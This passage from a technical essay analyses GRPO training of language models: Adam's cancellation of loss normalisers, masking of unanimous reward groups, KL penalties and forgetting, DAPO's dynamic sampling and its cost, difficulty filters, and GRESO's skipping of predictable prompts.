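The claim about noise is harder to support, because a larger divisor reduces the signal and the noise in the reward gradient by the same factor. If 64 of 256 groups are mixed, the gradient is equally noisy relative to its size whether the trainer divides by 64 or by 256. Reducing the relative noise would take more mixed groups, which is the reason for refilling the batch. The divisor matters only relative to something that does not shrink with the reward gradient, such as an auxiliary term or a fixed optimiser setting.

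### What Adam cancels

Trainers usually update language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

step = η × m / (√v + c)

where η is the learning rate and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient shrinks to a quarter, m and √v both shrink to a quarter, and the step stays almost the same.

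*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives this cancellation for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In that setting, multiplying the gradient by a constant makes a difference only when the gradients are small enough for c to matter. The same algebra applies to GRPO, but the consequences for unanimous groups described below are derived rather than measured.

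In a 32-billion-parameter model whose whole gradient has length 0.1, the typical gradient of a single weight is 0.1 divided by the square root of 32 billion, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. With c at the common value of 10⁻⁸, shrinking that gradient to a quarter makes the step about 5% smaller. The normaliser therefore has little effect if the share of unanimous groups is steady, and a slightly higher learning rate would make up for it.

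A change in the share of unanimous groups does affect the step size, because v usually averages over many more steps than m. With common settings, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the share jumps from 50% to 90%. The reward gradient falls to a fifth of its size and m soon follows, but √v still reflects the earlier, larger gradients, so the steps are up to five times too small until v adjusts. Similarly, when the share varies randomly between batches, those with few mixed groups move the weights less than those with many.

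A smaller step may be an advantage when few groups are mixed, because a batch with 4 mixed groups gives a much noisier estimate than one with 64. If the trainer masks zero-advantage responses and divides by the number of remaining groups, both batches get the same total weight, so each of the 4 groups counts 16 times as much as each of the 64. Masking can therefore make training noisier unless the trainer keeps the original divisor.

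Adam doesn't correct the relative weight of the auxiliary terms either, because it rescales the reward and auxiliary gradients together. When the reward gradient shrinks and Adam enlarges the step to compensate, it enlarges the auxiliary part too. If every group were unanimous for many steps, Adam could turn even a tiny but persistent KL gradient into steps of ordinary size.

### A bound on policy improvement

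Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a theoretical argument for masking. It concerns a single prompt. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a model π on that prompt, and π_k the current model. Let L be the average advantage of responses from the new model π, calculated with the current model's mean reward and standard deviation σ. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

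J(π) − J(π_k) ≥ L − 2 × (1 − σ)/σ × TV(π, π_k)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each response. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 1 for models with no responses in common. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the improvement, and its second term penalizes changing the model.

With right-or-wrong rewards, σ = √(p(1 − p)). The coefficient (1 − σ)/σ is 1 at p = 0.5, 2.3 at p = 0.9, 9.1 at p = 0.99 and 31 at p = 0.999. It grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, unless the advantage formula includes a small constant that caps it. Mroueh and colleagues argue that the penalty dominates the guarantee for prompts near these extremes. They take the root mean square of the coefficient over prompts, so a few extreme prompts can ruin the guarantee for the whole dataset. Masking removes those prompts from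 the average.

A weak guarantee doesn't show that training does harm, however, and the proof itself reveals how loose this one is. It starts from an exact equation:

L = (J(π) − J(π_k)) / σ

L, the average advantage under the new model, is the difference between the new and old models' average rewards, divided by σ. The true improvement is therefore σ × L, which is positive whenever L is, however small σ is. The penalty arises because the bound compares L, measured in standard deviations, with an improvement measured in units of reward.

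Suppose an update raises the success rate on a prompt from 0.99 to 0.995. L is then 0.050, and the total variation distance must be at least 0.005 because the probability of a correct answer has changed by that much. At best, the bound is 0.050 − 2 × 9.05 × 0.005 = −0.040, which allows for a loss of four percentage points even though the success rate has gone up.

The same happens at every success rate. If the true improvement is Δ, the distance is at least Δ, so the right-hand side is at most

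Δ/σ − 2(1 − σ)Δ/σ = −(1 − 2σ)Δ/σ

For right-or-wrong rewards, σ never exceeds 0.5, so this is zero at p = 0.5 and negative everywhere else. Apart from the small constant, the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement on any prompt. The factor of 2 is part of the reason, and rewards between 0 and 1 don't require it. Without it, the bound can be exact, though the coefficient still grows without limit.

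The bound and the mask also use different standard deviations. The bound uses the true σ over all the responses the model could give, which is zero only if the model always succeeds or always fails. The mask uses the standard deviation of the sampled rewards. At G = 16, all the responses to a prompt with p = 0.99 get the same reward on 85% of visits, and the mask drops the prompt. On the other 15%, the mask keeps it, although its coefficient is still 9.1. At G = 4, the mask would drop a prompt with p = 0.5 on 12.5% of visits, although its coefficient is the smallest possible.

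Dropping a prompt from the loss also does not protect the model's performance on it, because updates from other prompts still change the shared weights. The mask does not limit how much those updates change the model's behaviour on the dropped prompt.

### The GSM8K ablation

Mroueh and colleagues tested the mask by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. They used groups of 16 responses, 28 prompts per update and a KL coefficient of 0.1, and replaced the reference model with the latest model after every epoch. They measured Pass@1, the average share of correct answers, using 50 responses to each test question. Training was stable with the mask and Pass@1 reached 50%, whereas without it training was unstable and Pass@1 peaked at 45%.

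Their masked objective multiplies the reward term and the KL penalty by zero when a prompt has no reward variance. The reward term is already zero for those prompts, and the formula still averages over all prompts, so as written, the mask removes only the KL penalty on unanimous groups. If the software divided by the number of remaining responses, the normaliser changed too. In either case, the experiment doesn't test the coefficient in the bound, and it can't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the normaliser.

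The settings also make a large KL effect likely. The KL coefficient was 0.1, which is 2.5 times the value in *DeepSeekMath* and 100 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. The sampling temperature was also 0.1, which changes the probabilities of two candidate tokens from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9998 and 0.0002. This probably made most groups unanimous, although Mroueh and colleagues don't report how many were. With a low KL coefficient and a temperature of 1, the mask might make much less difference.

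Another run in the same ablation suggests that the instability could also be fixed without masking. Mroueh and colleagues left out the mask and generated responses with a copy of the model that they refreshed only every ten updates. Training was again stable and again reached 50%. The penalty on unanimous groups may therefore have contributed to the instability without being enough to cause it on its own. Their experiment with a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model compared sampling schedules and did not test the mask. They name small models and datasets as the main limitation of their work. Developers who mask in larger runs have usually changed other parts of the training recipe too.

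### Training on unanimous problems alone

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the 190 MATH problems for which all 512 attempts had the same result. The paper compares this run, which used groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001, with training on all of MATH. In the run on the 190 problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The paper concludes that such problems "primarily constrain policy deviation instead of driving capability growth".

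This matches the algebra. The KL gradient is also zero at the first step, so the model doesn't change until a group has mixed rewards, which can happen even on these problems. After that, the KL penalty pulls the model back toward where it started.

The experiment confirms that the model can't learn anything from the rewards in unanimous groups. But it doesn't test whether these groups interfere with learning from mixed groups, because the training set contained almost no mixed groups. In an ordinary batch, keeping the model close to the reference model could slow useful learning or prevent harmful drift.

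### When holding the model in place might help

If a trainer uses no auxiliary terms, masking changes only the normaliser, and Adam cancels most of that change. *DAPO* and *Magistral* both dropped the KL penalty, so the argument about auxiliary terms is weak for their recipes. If the trainer does use a KL penalty, its effect on unanimous groups may be useful, because a prompt that the model always answers correctly provides no reward gradient to preserve that behaviour, and updates from other prompts may cause the model to forget it.

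Liao, Gao and colleagues (*MCPO*, 2026) looked for this kind of forgetting while training Qwen3-8B-Base with groups of 16 responses. Prompts whose 16 responses were all correct grew to about a quarter of each batch. One training step later, the model's average accuracy on those prompts was only about 95%, which Liao and colleagues attribute to drift.

Selection could explain much of the drop. A model can answer a prompt correctly 16 times out of 16 even if its true success rate on that prompt is below 1. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, prompts that had just scored 16 out of 16 would have an average success rate of 17/18, or 94.4%, even if the model had not changed. The success rates in this run clustered near 0 and 1, so the expected drop is smaller. For one such distribution, Beta(½, ½), the average would be 97%. Sampling the same prompts twice from an unchanged model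 would show how much of the drop comes from selection rather than from a change in the model.

Qin and colleagues report that 269 of 1,275 later checks on all-correct prompts (21%) produced mixed groups. The same caution applies, because even if the model stayed the same, nearly half of the second groups would be mixed with evenly spread success rates, and about 29% would be with the Beta(½, ½) distribution. Their controlled comparison is more informative. They started from one checkpoint and returned the same prompts to training either at once or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell behind that of prompts reviewed at once.

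Liao and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting with a KL penalty that applies only to all-correct groups. The penalty compares the model with its own state before the latest gradient step and ignores changes of up to 0.01 in a token's log-probability. Adding it to their reweighting of mixed groups raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.4% to 44.6%, which is 10 more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight responses each). Qin and colleagues later tested the complete method on eight image-and-text benchmarks. It averaged 61.3%, against 60.3% for GRPO and 61.0% for *DAPO*.

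These results don't support the ordinary KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a fixed reference on every prompt. On an all-correct group, the pull may preserve a working solution if the reference model could already solve the problem, but on an all-wrong group it keeps the model close to behaviour that may be no better than its current behaviour.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, built this distinction into their method. Before training, they sorted problems by how well the initial model solved them. They applied no KL penalty to the difficult problems, and penalised departures from the initial model's answers on those it solved almost every time. GRPO usually uses reverse KL, which is averaged over the current model's responses and so barely penalises the model for no longer producing a solution. Forward KL is averaged over the initial model's responses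 and penalises such losses heavily. Models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems that they had solved before. Models trained with forward KL, or a related symmetric measure, retained more of them.

Studies of forgetting across tasks give the ordinary KL penalty little support. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty and found a similar trade-off in both cases between gains on the target task and losses on others. In *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot. The two findings are compatible because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and tends to keep the divergence small even without a penalty.

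Masking can also be combined with other ways to prevent forgetting. Qin and colleagues put all-correct prompts in a queue and reused some of them every five steps. The reused prompts replaced about 2% of the training prompts overall, and each trained the model only if its new group was mixed. Average accuracy on the eight benchmarks was 64.1%, compared with 60.3% for plain GRPO, with no KL penalty on the unanimous groups.

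### An ablation to separate the effects

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the divisor and the KL penalty independently. It would keep the prompts, group size and KL coefficient fixed, and would not refill the batch. In the table, ā is the average KL gradient over all groups and ā_mixed is the average over mixed groups only.

| Version of the loss | Update |
|---|---|
| No mask | (1 − u) ḡ + ā |
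| Reward term divided by the number of mixed groups, KL on every group | ḡ + ā |
| Full mask, dividing by the number of mixed groups | ḡ + ā_mixed |
| Full mask, dividing by the original number of groups | (1 − u)(ḡ + ā_mixed) |

The two fully masked versions differ only in their normaliser, so any performance gap between them measures its effect. The most important comparison is between the full mask and the version that rescales the reward term but keeps the KL penalty on every group. If they perform equally well, the problem without masking was that the penalty had too much weight, and a lower coefficient would also fix it. If the version that keeps the penalty does worse, penalising unanimous groups is itself harmful. If it does better, the penalty is useful on those groups, and further runs should apply it to all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

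The GSM8K setup of Mroueh and colleagues would be a good place to start, because it showed a five-point gap. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show whether the gap is reliable, and repeating it with a KL coefficient of 0.001 would show whether the gap persists at a coefficient closer to current practice.

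## The case for replacing unanimous groups with fresh ones

A trainer that masks unanimous groups ends up with a smaller batch. In March 2025, *DAPO* proposed dynamic sampling, in which the trainer discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO* argues that as training proceeds, all of the model's responses are correct on more and more prompts, so fewer groups contribute to each update. The gradient then shrinks, and its noise grows relative to its size.

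Adam largely compensates for a smaller gradient, so noise is the stronger reason to replace unanimous groups. The noise in an average over n independent groups is proportional to 1/√n. If 75% of a batch of 512 groups are unanimous, only 128 contribute to the gradient. Refilling the batch to 512 mixed groups halves the relative noise.

### How dynamic sampling works

The published algorithm repeats these steps:

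1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes G responses to each.
2. A checker scores the responses.
3. The trainer throws away every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and adds the others to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, the trainer returns to step 1 without updating the model.
5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and makes its updates.

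The weights stay fixed while the buffer fills, so all the groups in it come from the same model.

The test in step 3 counts only correct answers, but *DAPO* also penalises answers that come close to the length limit. Sixteen wrong answers of different lengths can therefore get different rewards and have non-zero advantages. The trainer still discards them, so a group whose rewards differ only in the length penalty never updates the model.

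Other papers use "dynamic sampling" more loosely. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), the runs with this label drop unanimous groups without replacing them, which is masking. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets both a success and a failure, whereas *DAPO* samples other prompts instead.

### The gain from 42 to 50

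*DAPO* trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B with 512 prompts per round and 16 responses to each. It added its techniques to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + truncated answers left out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for long answers | 41 |
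| + loss averaged over tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brings the largest gain in the table. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it contributes most to *DAPO*'s advantage over GRPO.

The table can't establish that, because it shows only one of the 120 orders in which the developers could have added five techniques. Suppose two techniques each raise a score from 40 to 48 on their own, and to 50 together. Whichever is added first gets credit for 8 points, and the other gets 2. Interactions are likely here, since a higher clipping limit keeps the responses more varied, which may affect how many groups are mixed. The table also gives only one score per recipe, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown, and the last recipe generates more responses per update than the others.

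Experiments that switch only dynamic sampling on and off have found smaller effects, though on smaller models. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 300 updates, with three random seeds each. Dynamic sampling raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.6 to 1.7 points, but required generating 2.4 to 2.9 times as many responses. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% with dynamic sampling and 71.2% without it. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, found that dynamic sampling slightly improved correlations with the reference scores, by 0.006 and 0.008, but went back to GRPO because dynamic sampling made each epoch about 40% longer.

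*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling. It suggests that the method may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. This can't happen under *DAPO*'s rule, because every group it keeps contains at least one correct answer. The experiment may therefore have tested a different filter.

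### The claim about training time

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training down. If the trainer waits for every response before updating the model, the few longest responses determine how long generation takes, and hardware that would otherwise sit idle can work on the extra groups. The paper reports that total training time didn't change much, and that the run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

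Replacing unanimous groups works best if the trainer generates all the extra groups at once. The published algorithm waits until a round ends to check whether the buffer is full. If it isn't, the trainer must also wait for the longest response in the next round.

Counting updates also leaves out the extra responses generated to replace unanimous groups. *DAPO* passed the 47 points of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the same base model with half as many training steps, but that comparison counts only updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that a run with dynamic sampling normally needs several rounds of sampling per update, and gives five as an example.

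### What a full batch costs

If a share s of the groups the trainer samples are unanimous, each new group is mixed with probability 1 − s. The trainer therefore has to sample an average of 1/(1 − s) groups to find a mixed one, and N/(1 − s) to fill a batch of N mixed groups.

| Unanimous share s | Cost relative to GRPO | Groups sampled for a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 512 |
| 44% | 1.8 | 914 |
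| 75% | 4 | 2,048 |
| 95% | 20 | 10,240 |

For a single prompt, s is p^G + (1 − p)^G, so the expected number of responses per mixed group is G/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G). *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training robot-control models, also derives this formula. At p = 0.1, groups of eight require 1.76 times as many responses as they would if every group were mixed, and groups of four require 2.91 times as many. Groups of four still require fewer responses per mixed group, about 12 compared with 14.

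Filling a batch with usable groups tends to require more sampling as training proceeds. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) followed a production run for 88 steps, during which the share of usable groups fell from 53% to 27%. By the formula, the number of responses needed for a full batch rose from 1.9 to 3.7 times that of plain GRPO. Bay and Yearick measured 3.5-fold oversampling in their simulated run. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which trained a model for Chinese school mathematics, generated up to 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch.

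The share of mixed groups, s, has to be measured in the run that refills its batches. When Okonkwo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with plain GRPO, 47% of groups were mixed, which would imply sampling 2.1 groups for each one kept. With dynamic sampling, only 41% were mixed, perhaps because the model learned to solve its prompts sooner, and the measured figure was 2.4.

The formula also holds only if the trainer can stop at exactly N mixed groups. If it samples in rounds of N prompts, a single unanimous group in the first round forces a second round and doubles the number of responses. This may be why *MR-IQA-2* recorded 1.87 times as many responses, although the formula gives 1.19 for the 15.75% of groups that were unanimous in the GRPO run.

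Developers have found several ways to waste less:

- *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) uses the share of mixed groups in earlier steps to decide how many prompts to sample, so that one round is usually enough.
- *Attention as a Compass* (2025) also samples once per step, but keeps every usable group and lets the batch size vary around its target.
- *Confucius3-Math* saves surplus mixed groups for the next batch. They come from a slightly older model, but correcting for that made little difference.
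- Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, who trained a model to write database queries, sample 12 times as many prompts as they need in a single call and leave any unfilled places empty.

The method of Kakkar and colleagues limits the waiting time and, on average, fills the batch as long as at least one group in 12 is mixed. But it generates all 12 candidate groups for each place in the batch, even when two would have been enough.

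*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) avoids extra generation by using some mixed groups twice. With 300 mixed groups and mini-batches of 64, for example, it repeats 20 groups to fill five mini-batches. It picks those with the highest success rates, so the easiest prompts get double weight. Repeating a group adds no information, so this fills the batch without reducing the noise.

### Why refilling amounts to a larger batch

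Suppose the trainer samples M groups before it has N mixed ones, and let hᵢ be the reward gradient of group i. Plain GRPO on all M groups would give

(1/M) Σ hᵢ

With dynamic sampling, the trainer sums over the mixed groups only and divides by N. The unanimous groups contribute zero, so the two sums are equal, and

refilled update = (M/N) × GRPO update on all M groups

If the loss has no auxiliary terms, a refilled batch therefore moves the model in the same direction as one large batch of ordinary GRPO, but the step is M/N times as long, which is close to 1/(1 − s). With s = 75% and N = 512, dynamic sampling is equivalent to GRPO with about 2,048 prompts per update and a learning rate four times as high.

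There is one small difference, the stopping rule. Dynamic sampling fixes the number of mixed groups and lets M vary, whereas GRPO fixes M and lets the number of mixed groups vary. In a batch of 2,048 with s = 75%, that number would typically be within about 20 of 512. The stopping rule introduces no bias, because each group that survives is still a random draw from all the mixed groups the model could produce. The average over many such draws is

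E[h | mixed] = E[h] / (1 − s)

since E[h] is (1 − s) times the average over mixed groups plus s times zero. Okonkwo and colleagues prove a version of this result and conclude that dynamic sampling leaves GRPO's objective unchanged. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) has a similar lemma for single responses, according to which removing one with zero advantage doesn't change the expected gradient if the divisor stays the same.

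So dynamic sampling provides a larger batch and a step size that doesn't shrink as more groups become unanimous. The natural control is GRPO with the same number of sampled prompts, which *DAPO*'s table doesn't include. A larger batch also uses up the data faster, so sampling 2,048 prompts per update goes through *DAPO*'s 17,000 problems in about 8 updates instead of 33.

Gan and colleagues argue that filtering out unanimous groups changes the balance of the update. They prove that on a hard prompt, it increases the average magnitude of the advantage more for wrong responses than for correct ones. With eight responses per group and a 10% chance that each is correct, the average grows by a factor of 1.92 for wrong responses and hardly changes for correct ones. They infer that the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes instead of learning from its rare successes.

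The theorem is right, but it doesn't show that dynamic sampling causes an imbalance between positive and negative advantages. The average magnitude of wrong responses' advantages rises by a factor of 1.92 because the filter removes wrong responses whose advantage was zero. Only 52% of the wrong responses remain, and 0.52 × 1.92 is about 1, so their total contribution is about the same as before. Within every mixed group, the advantages still sum to zero. Gan and colleagues double the advantages of correct responses on hard prompts, which may well help, but not by correcting an imbalance from dynamic sampling.

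### Where the equivalence breaks down

The factor M/N applies when the trainer divides by the number of groups or responses. If it divides by the number of tokens in the batch, the factor is the number of tokens in all M groups divided by the number in the mixed ones. The direction of a single update doesn't change, but its size depends on response lengths, which vary from step to step. The formula printed in *DAPO* divides by the tokens of each group separately, which would make the factor M/N again.

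Splitting the batch into mini-batches makes the two methods differ more. *DAPO* divides its 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches, each with 32 mixed groups. A GRPO run on 2,048 prompts could keep its mini-batches at 32 groups, but then it would make 64 updates with about 8 mixed groups in each. By the last of these, the model would have moved further from the one that generated the responses, and clipping would probably affect more tokens. It could instead use 16 mini-batches of 128 groups. Each would contain 32 mixed groups on average, but some would have 25 and others 40. Because each update changes the model that the next one starts from, the two runs would gradually diverge.

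### Filters stricter than "not unanimous"

If a group with 8 correct answers out of 16 teaches the model more than one with a single correct answer, the trainer could discard nearly unanimous groups too. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea and gave a theoretical argument for it.

They measure how much a prompt can teach by the distance between the initial model and the ideal one, meaning the model that best trades reward against a KL penalty with weight β. The ideal model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With right-or-wrong rewards, the KL divergence from the initial model to the ideal one is

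D = log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

D is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where no reweighting can change the success rate. Expanding D in powers of 1/β gives a leading term of p(1 − p)/(2β²), which Bae and colleagues present as a lower bound on D. This term is proportional to the reward variance and peaks at p = 0.5, so they recommend prompts of intermediate difficulty.

The expansion is accurate only when β is large, and trainers use small values. At β = 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, the supposed lower bound for p = 0.5 is 78, but D itself is only 11.8. D also doesn't peak at intermediate p at that β. It is 20.8 at p = 0.05 and 1.2 at p = 0.95, so by this measure the model has the most to learn from hard prompts. That doesn't make them efficient to train on, since at p = 0.05 all 16 responses are wrong 44% of the time, but the argument for intermediate difficulty has to come from experiments.

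Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, after a short phase of supervised training. They refilled the batch until every group had a success rate in the chosen range.

| Success rates kept | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All groups (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
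| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

The five scores in the second row actually average 28.1%, so removing only the unanimous groups may have gained nearly two points instead of one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, removing only those groups raised the average from 39.6% to 39.9%, and using the range from 0.3 to 0.7 raised it to 41.8%.

These differences are small given the size of the tests. One benchmark has 30 AIME problems, and a single extra correct answer there raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The results of the one-sided filters also suggest considerable noise. Discarding only the all-wrong groups lowered the average to 24.9%, and discarding only the all-correct ones lowered it to 24.2%, although discarding both raised it. If unanimous groups contribute nothing, each one-sided filter should have scored between plain GRPO and the full filter. Another possible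 reason for the lower scores is that Bae and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting and consistent language, so the filters may have removed some groups with non-zero advantages.

A stricter filter discards groups that do have a reward gradient, so unlike a larger batch, it changes what the model is trained to do. It also requires generating more responses. With 16 responses per group, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 admits only groups with 7, 8 or 9 correct answers. Even when a prompt's success rate is exactly 0.5, 45% of its groups fall outside that range, compared with 8% for the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Bae and colleagues found that the strictest filter overtook plain GRPO in less than half as many updates, but needed so many more responses that training took longer overall.

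*ReNCE* (2026) keeps a prompt only if at least one response is correct and no more than half are. It reports that this one-sided limit worked significantly better than discarding only the unanimous groups. One-sided filters did poorly in the experiments by Bae and colleagues, but those filters always kept the unanimous groups at one end, whereas *ReNCE* removes them at both. *ReNCE* also trains with a different loss, so the benefit of favoring hard prompts may not carry over to GRPO.

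### Slow responses and fast prompts

Refilling the batch means generating more responses, and every update has to wait for them to finish. In the production run that Zhang and colleagues studied, responses at one representative step ranged from 104 tokens to the limit of 100,000, with a median of 13,400. *DAPO* argues that extra groups can use idle hardware during the wait, but Zhang and colleagues found the hardware fully occupied until the last long responses. They calculated that even a perfect ordering of the work would speed generation up by a factor of only 1.22.

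They therefore stop some groups early. As the responses in a group finish, their system checks whether the rewards already differ and uses past groups to estimate the chance that the whole group will be usable. If replacing the group would be more efficient than finishing it, the system sets it aside and starts another prompt. It keeps the partial group and can resume it later, because stopping groups permanently would remove too many from hard and easy prompts. Generation took 37.4% less time than before, and the system recovered 98.9% of the groups it would otherwise have kept.

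Bae and colleagues avoid the wait more simply. They generate groups in parallel, add each one to the batch as soon as it passes the filter, and cancel any still running when the batch is full. But the batch then favors prompts whose responses finish quickly. If half of all mixed groups take one minute and the rest take ten, a batch that closes after two minutes contains only the fast ones. Because the batch is no longer a random sample of the mixed groups, filtering is no longer equivalent to using a larger batch, and the model trains on too little of the long reasoning that hard problems may need.

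Their queue offsets some of this bias. It starts with the prompts that the model has completed least often, and a cancelled prompt doesn't count as completed, so it starts early in the next step. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter remedy for systems that update in lockstep, which is to wait until every candidate group has finished and then choose at random among the usable ones. This removes the bias but requires waiting for even the slowest group.

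In asynchronous systems, which generate and train at the same time, the bias is worst at the beginning, when only short responses have had time to finish. To counter this, the system described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) limits how many responses from each dataset can be in progress at once, and it can discard some of the short responses that finish first. If the system cancels no jobs, the long responses eventually arrive and the mix of lengths stabilizes.

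### The hardest prompts

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards the prompts the model most needs to learn. When every prompt has the same group size, the hardest prompts nearly always produce groups with no correct responses, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty.

The observation is correct, but it applies equally to plain GRPO, which gets no reward gradient from those groups either. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, a prompt produces a mixed group on 7.7% of visits, and dynamic sampling keeps all of them. The prompt's weight relative to the others is the same as in GRPO, and because each update draws on more prompts, these rare successes appear more often per update. The limitation comes from the fixed group size. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes generating more responses for harder prompts and describes this as compatible with dynamic sampling.

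Some papers present the filter as an advantage for hard prompts, because a discarded prompt stays in the dataset and can return once the model has improved. *DLER* (2025) trains models to reason in fewer tokens. Early in training, about half of the prompts earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, mostly because the answers were too long. As the model learned to be brief, more of these prompts produced mixed groups, so *DLER* describes dynamic sampling as an implicit curriculum. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to reach target states in text-based environments, and likewise uses dynamic sampling to focus training on targets near the limit of the model's current ability.

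Plain GRPO has the same curriculum, though, because its prompts also begin to contribute when their groups become mixed. Without dynamic sampling, response lengths in *DLER* levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, despite a limit of 4,000. *DLER* attributes this to easy prompts dominating the batch, but all-correct groups can't dominate in this way if rewards affect the model only through group-relative advantages. Any improvement more likely comes from the larger effective batch.

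Dynamic sampling gets no training signal from prompts that the model always or never solves, but it still generates a full group of responses each time one comes up. *ReNCE* avoids some of this computation by permanently removing prompts once the model gets more than 80% of its responses right. A similar rule for hard prompts would be riskier, because the model might still be able to solve a prompt after getting a whole group wrong.

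## The case for predicting unanimous groups before paying for them

Dynamic sampling can identify a unanimous group only after the model has generated it, when most of the compute time has already been spent. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) timed dynamic sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that generation took 155.9 of the 178.0 hours, while model updates took 16.1. For agents that act over many turns, *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) puts generation at about 95% of the total time. Dropping unanimous groups from the loss after generation saves only part of the remaining time.

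A trainer that could predict which groups will be unanimous would generate fewer of them, and the predictions wouldn't have to be very accurate. If 80% of groups are unanimous, the trainer generates an average of five groups for every mixed one. If predictions raise the mixed share of generated groups from 20% to 70%, that average falls to about 1.4, even though three in ten of the generated groups are still unanimous.

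### Skipping prompts with a unanimous history

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and recorded which prompts had unanimous groups in each epoch, or pass through the data. More than 90% of the prompts that were unanimous in a given epoch had also been unanimous in an earlier one. Of the prompts that had been unanimous before, about 80% were unanimous again and the rest had become mixed.

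These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because about 80% of all groups were unanimous late in training. At that rate, even if each epoch were independent of the others, 96% of unanimous prompts would have been unanimous in at least one of the previous two epochs, and 80% of previously unanimous prompts would be unanimous again. The filter that Zheng and colleagues built on this pattern provides better evidence. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it kept the share of mixed groups above 70%, while under dynamic sampling that share fell to about 20%.

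The filter, called GRESO, works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a prompt and looks up z, the number of most recent visits in a row that produced a unanimous group.
2. It skips the prompt with probability 1 − p_e^z, where p_e is an exploration probability between 0 and 1.
3. It generates groups for the prompts it didn't skip, discards the unanimous ones and repeats until the batch is full.

With p_e = 0.5, the trainer skips a prompt half the time after one unanimous group and 87.5% of the time after three in a row. A mixed group resets z to zero. As long as p_e is above zero, the skip probability never reaches 1, so any prompt can still be sampled again.

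GRESO adjusts p_e automatically, based on the user's target for the share of unanimous groups. The target was 25% in all the experiments (8.3% all correct and 16.7% all wrong). All-correct and all-wrong prompts have separate values of p_e. After each step, each value goes down by one percentage point if there were too many groups of that kind and up by one point otherwise. Zheng and colleagues allowed more all-wrong groups because they expected a stronger model to gain more from retrying hard problems.

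GRESO also shrinks the last sampling round. If the batch still needs 20 groups and 30% of groups have been unanimous so far, GRESO samples 1.25 × 20/0.7, or about 36 prompts, instead of a full round.

The table compares training times over 1,000 steps on the *DAPO* problems combined with MATH and gives the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on six benchmarks.

| Model | Dynamic sampling | GRESO |
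|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 52.6 hours, 48.4% | 37.9 hours, 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 101.9 hours, 61.0% | 72.7 hours, 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 178.0 hours, 57.8% | 88.3 hours, 57.5% |

Part of the saving came from shrinking the last round, which the baseline always sampled in full. This change reduced the baseline's sampling even without prediction, mainly early in training.

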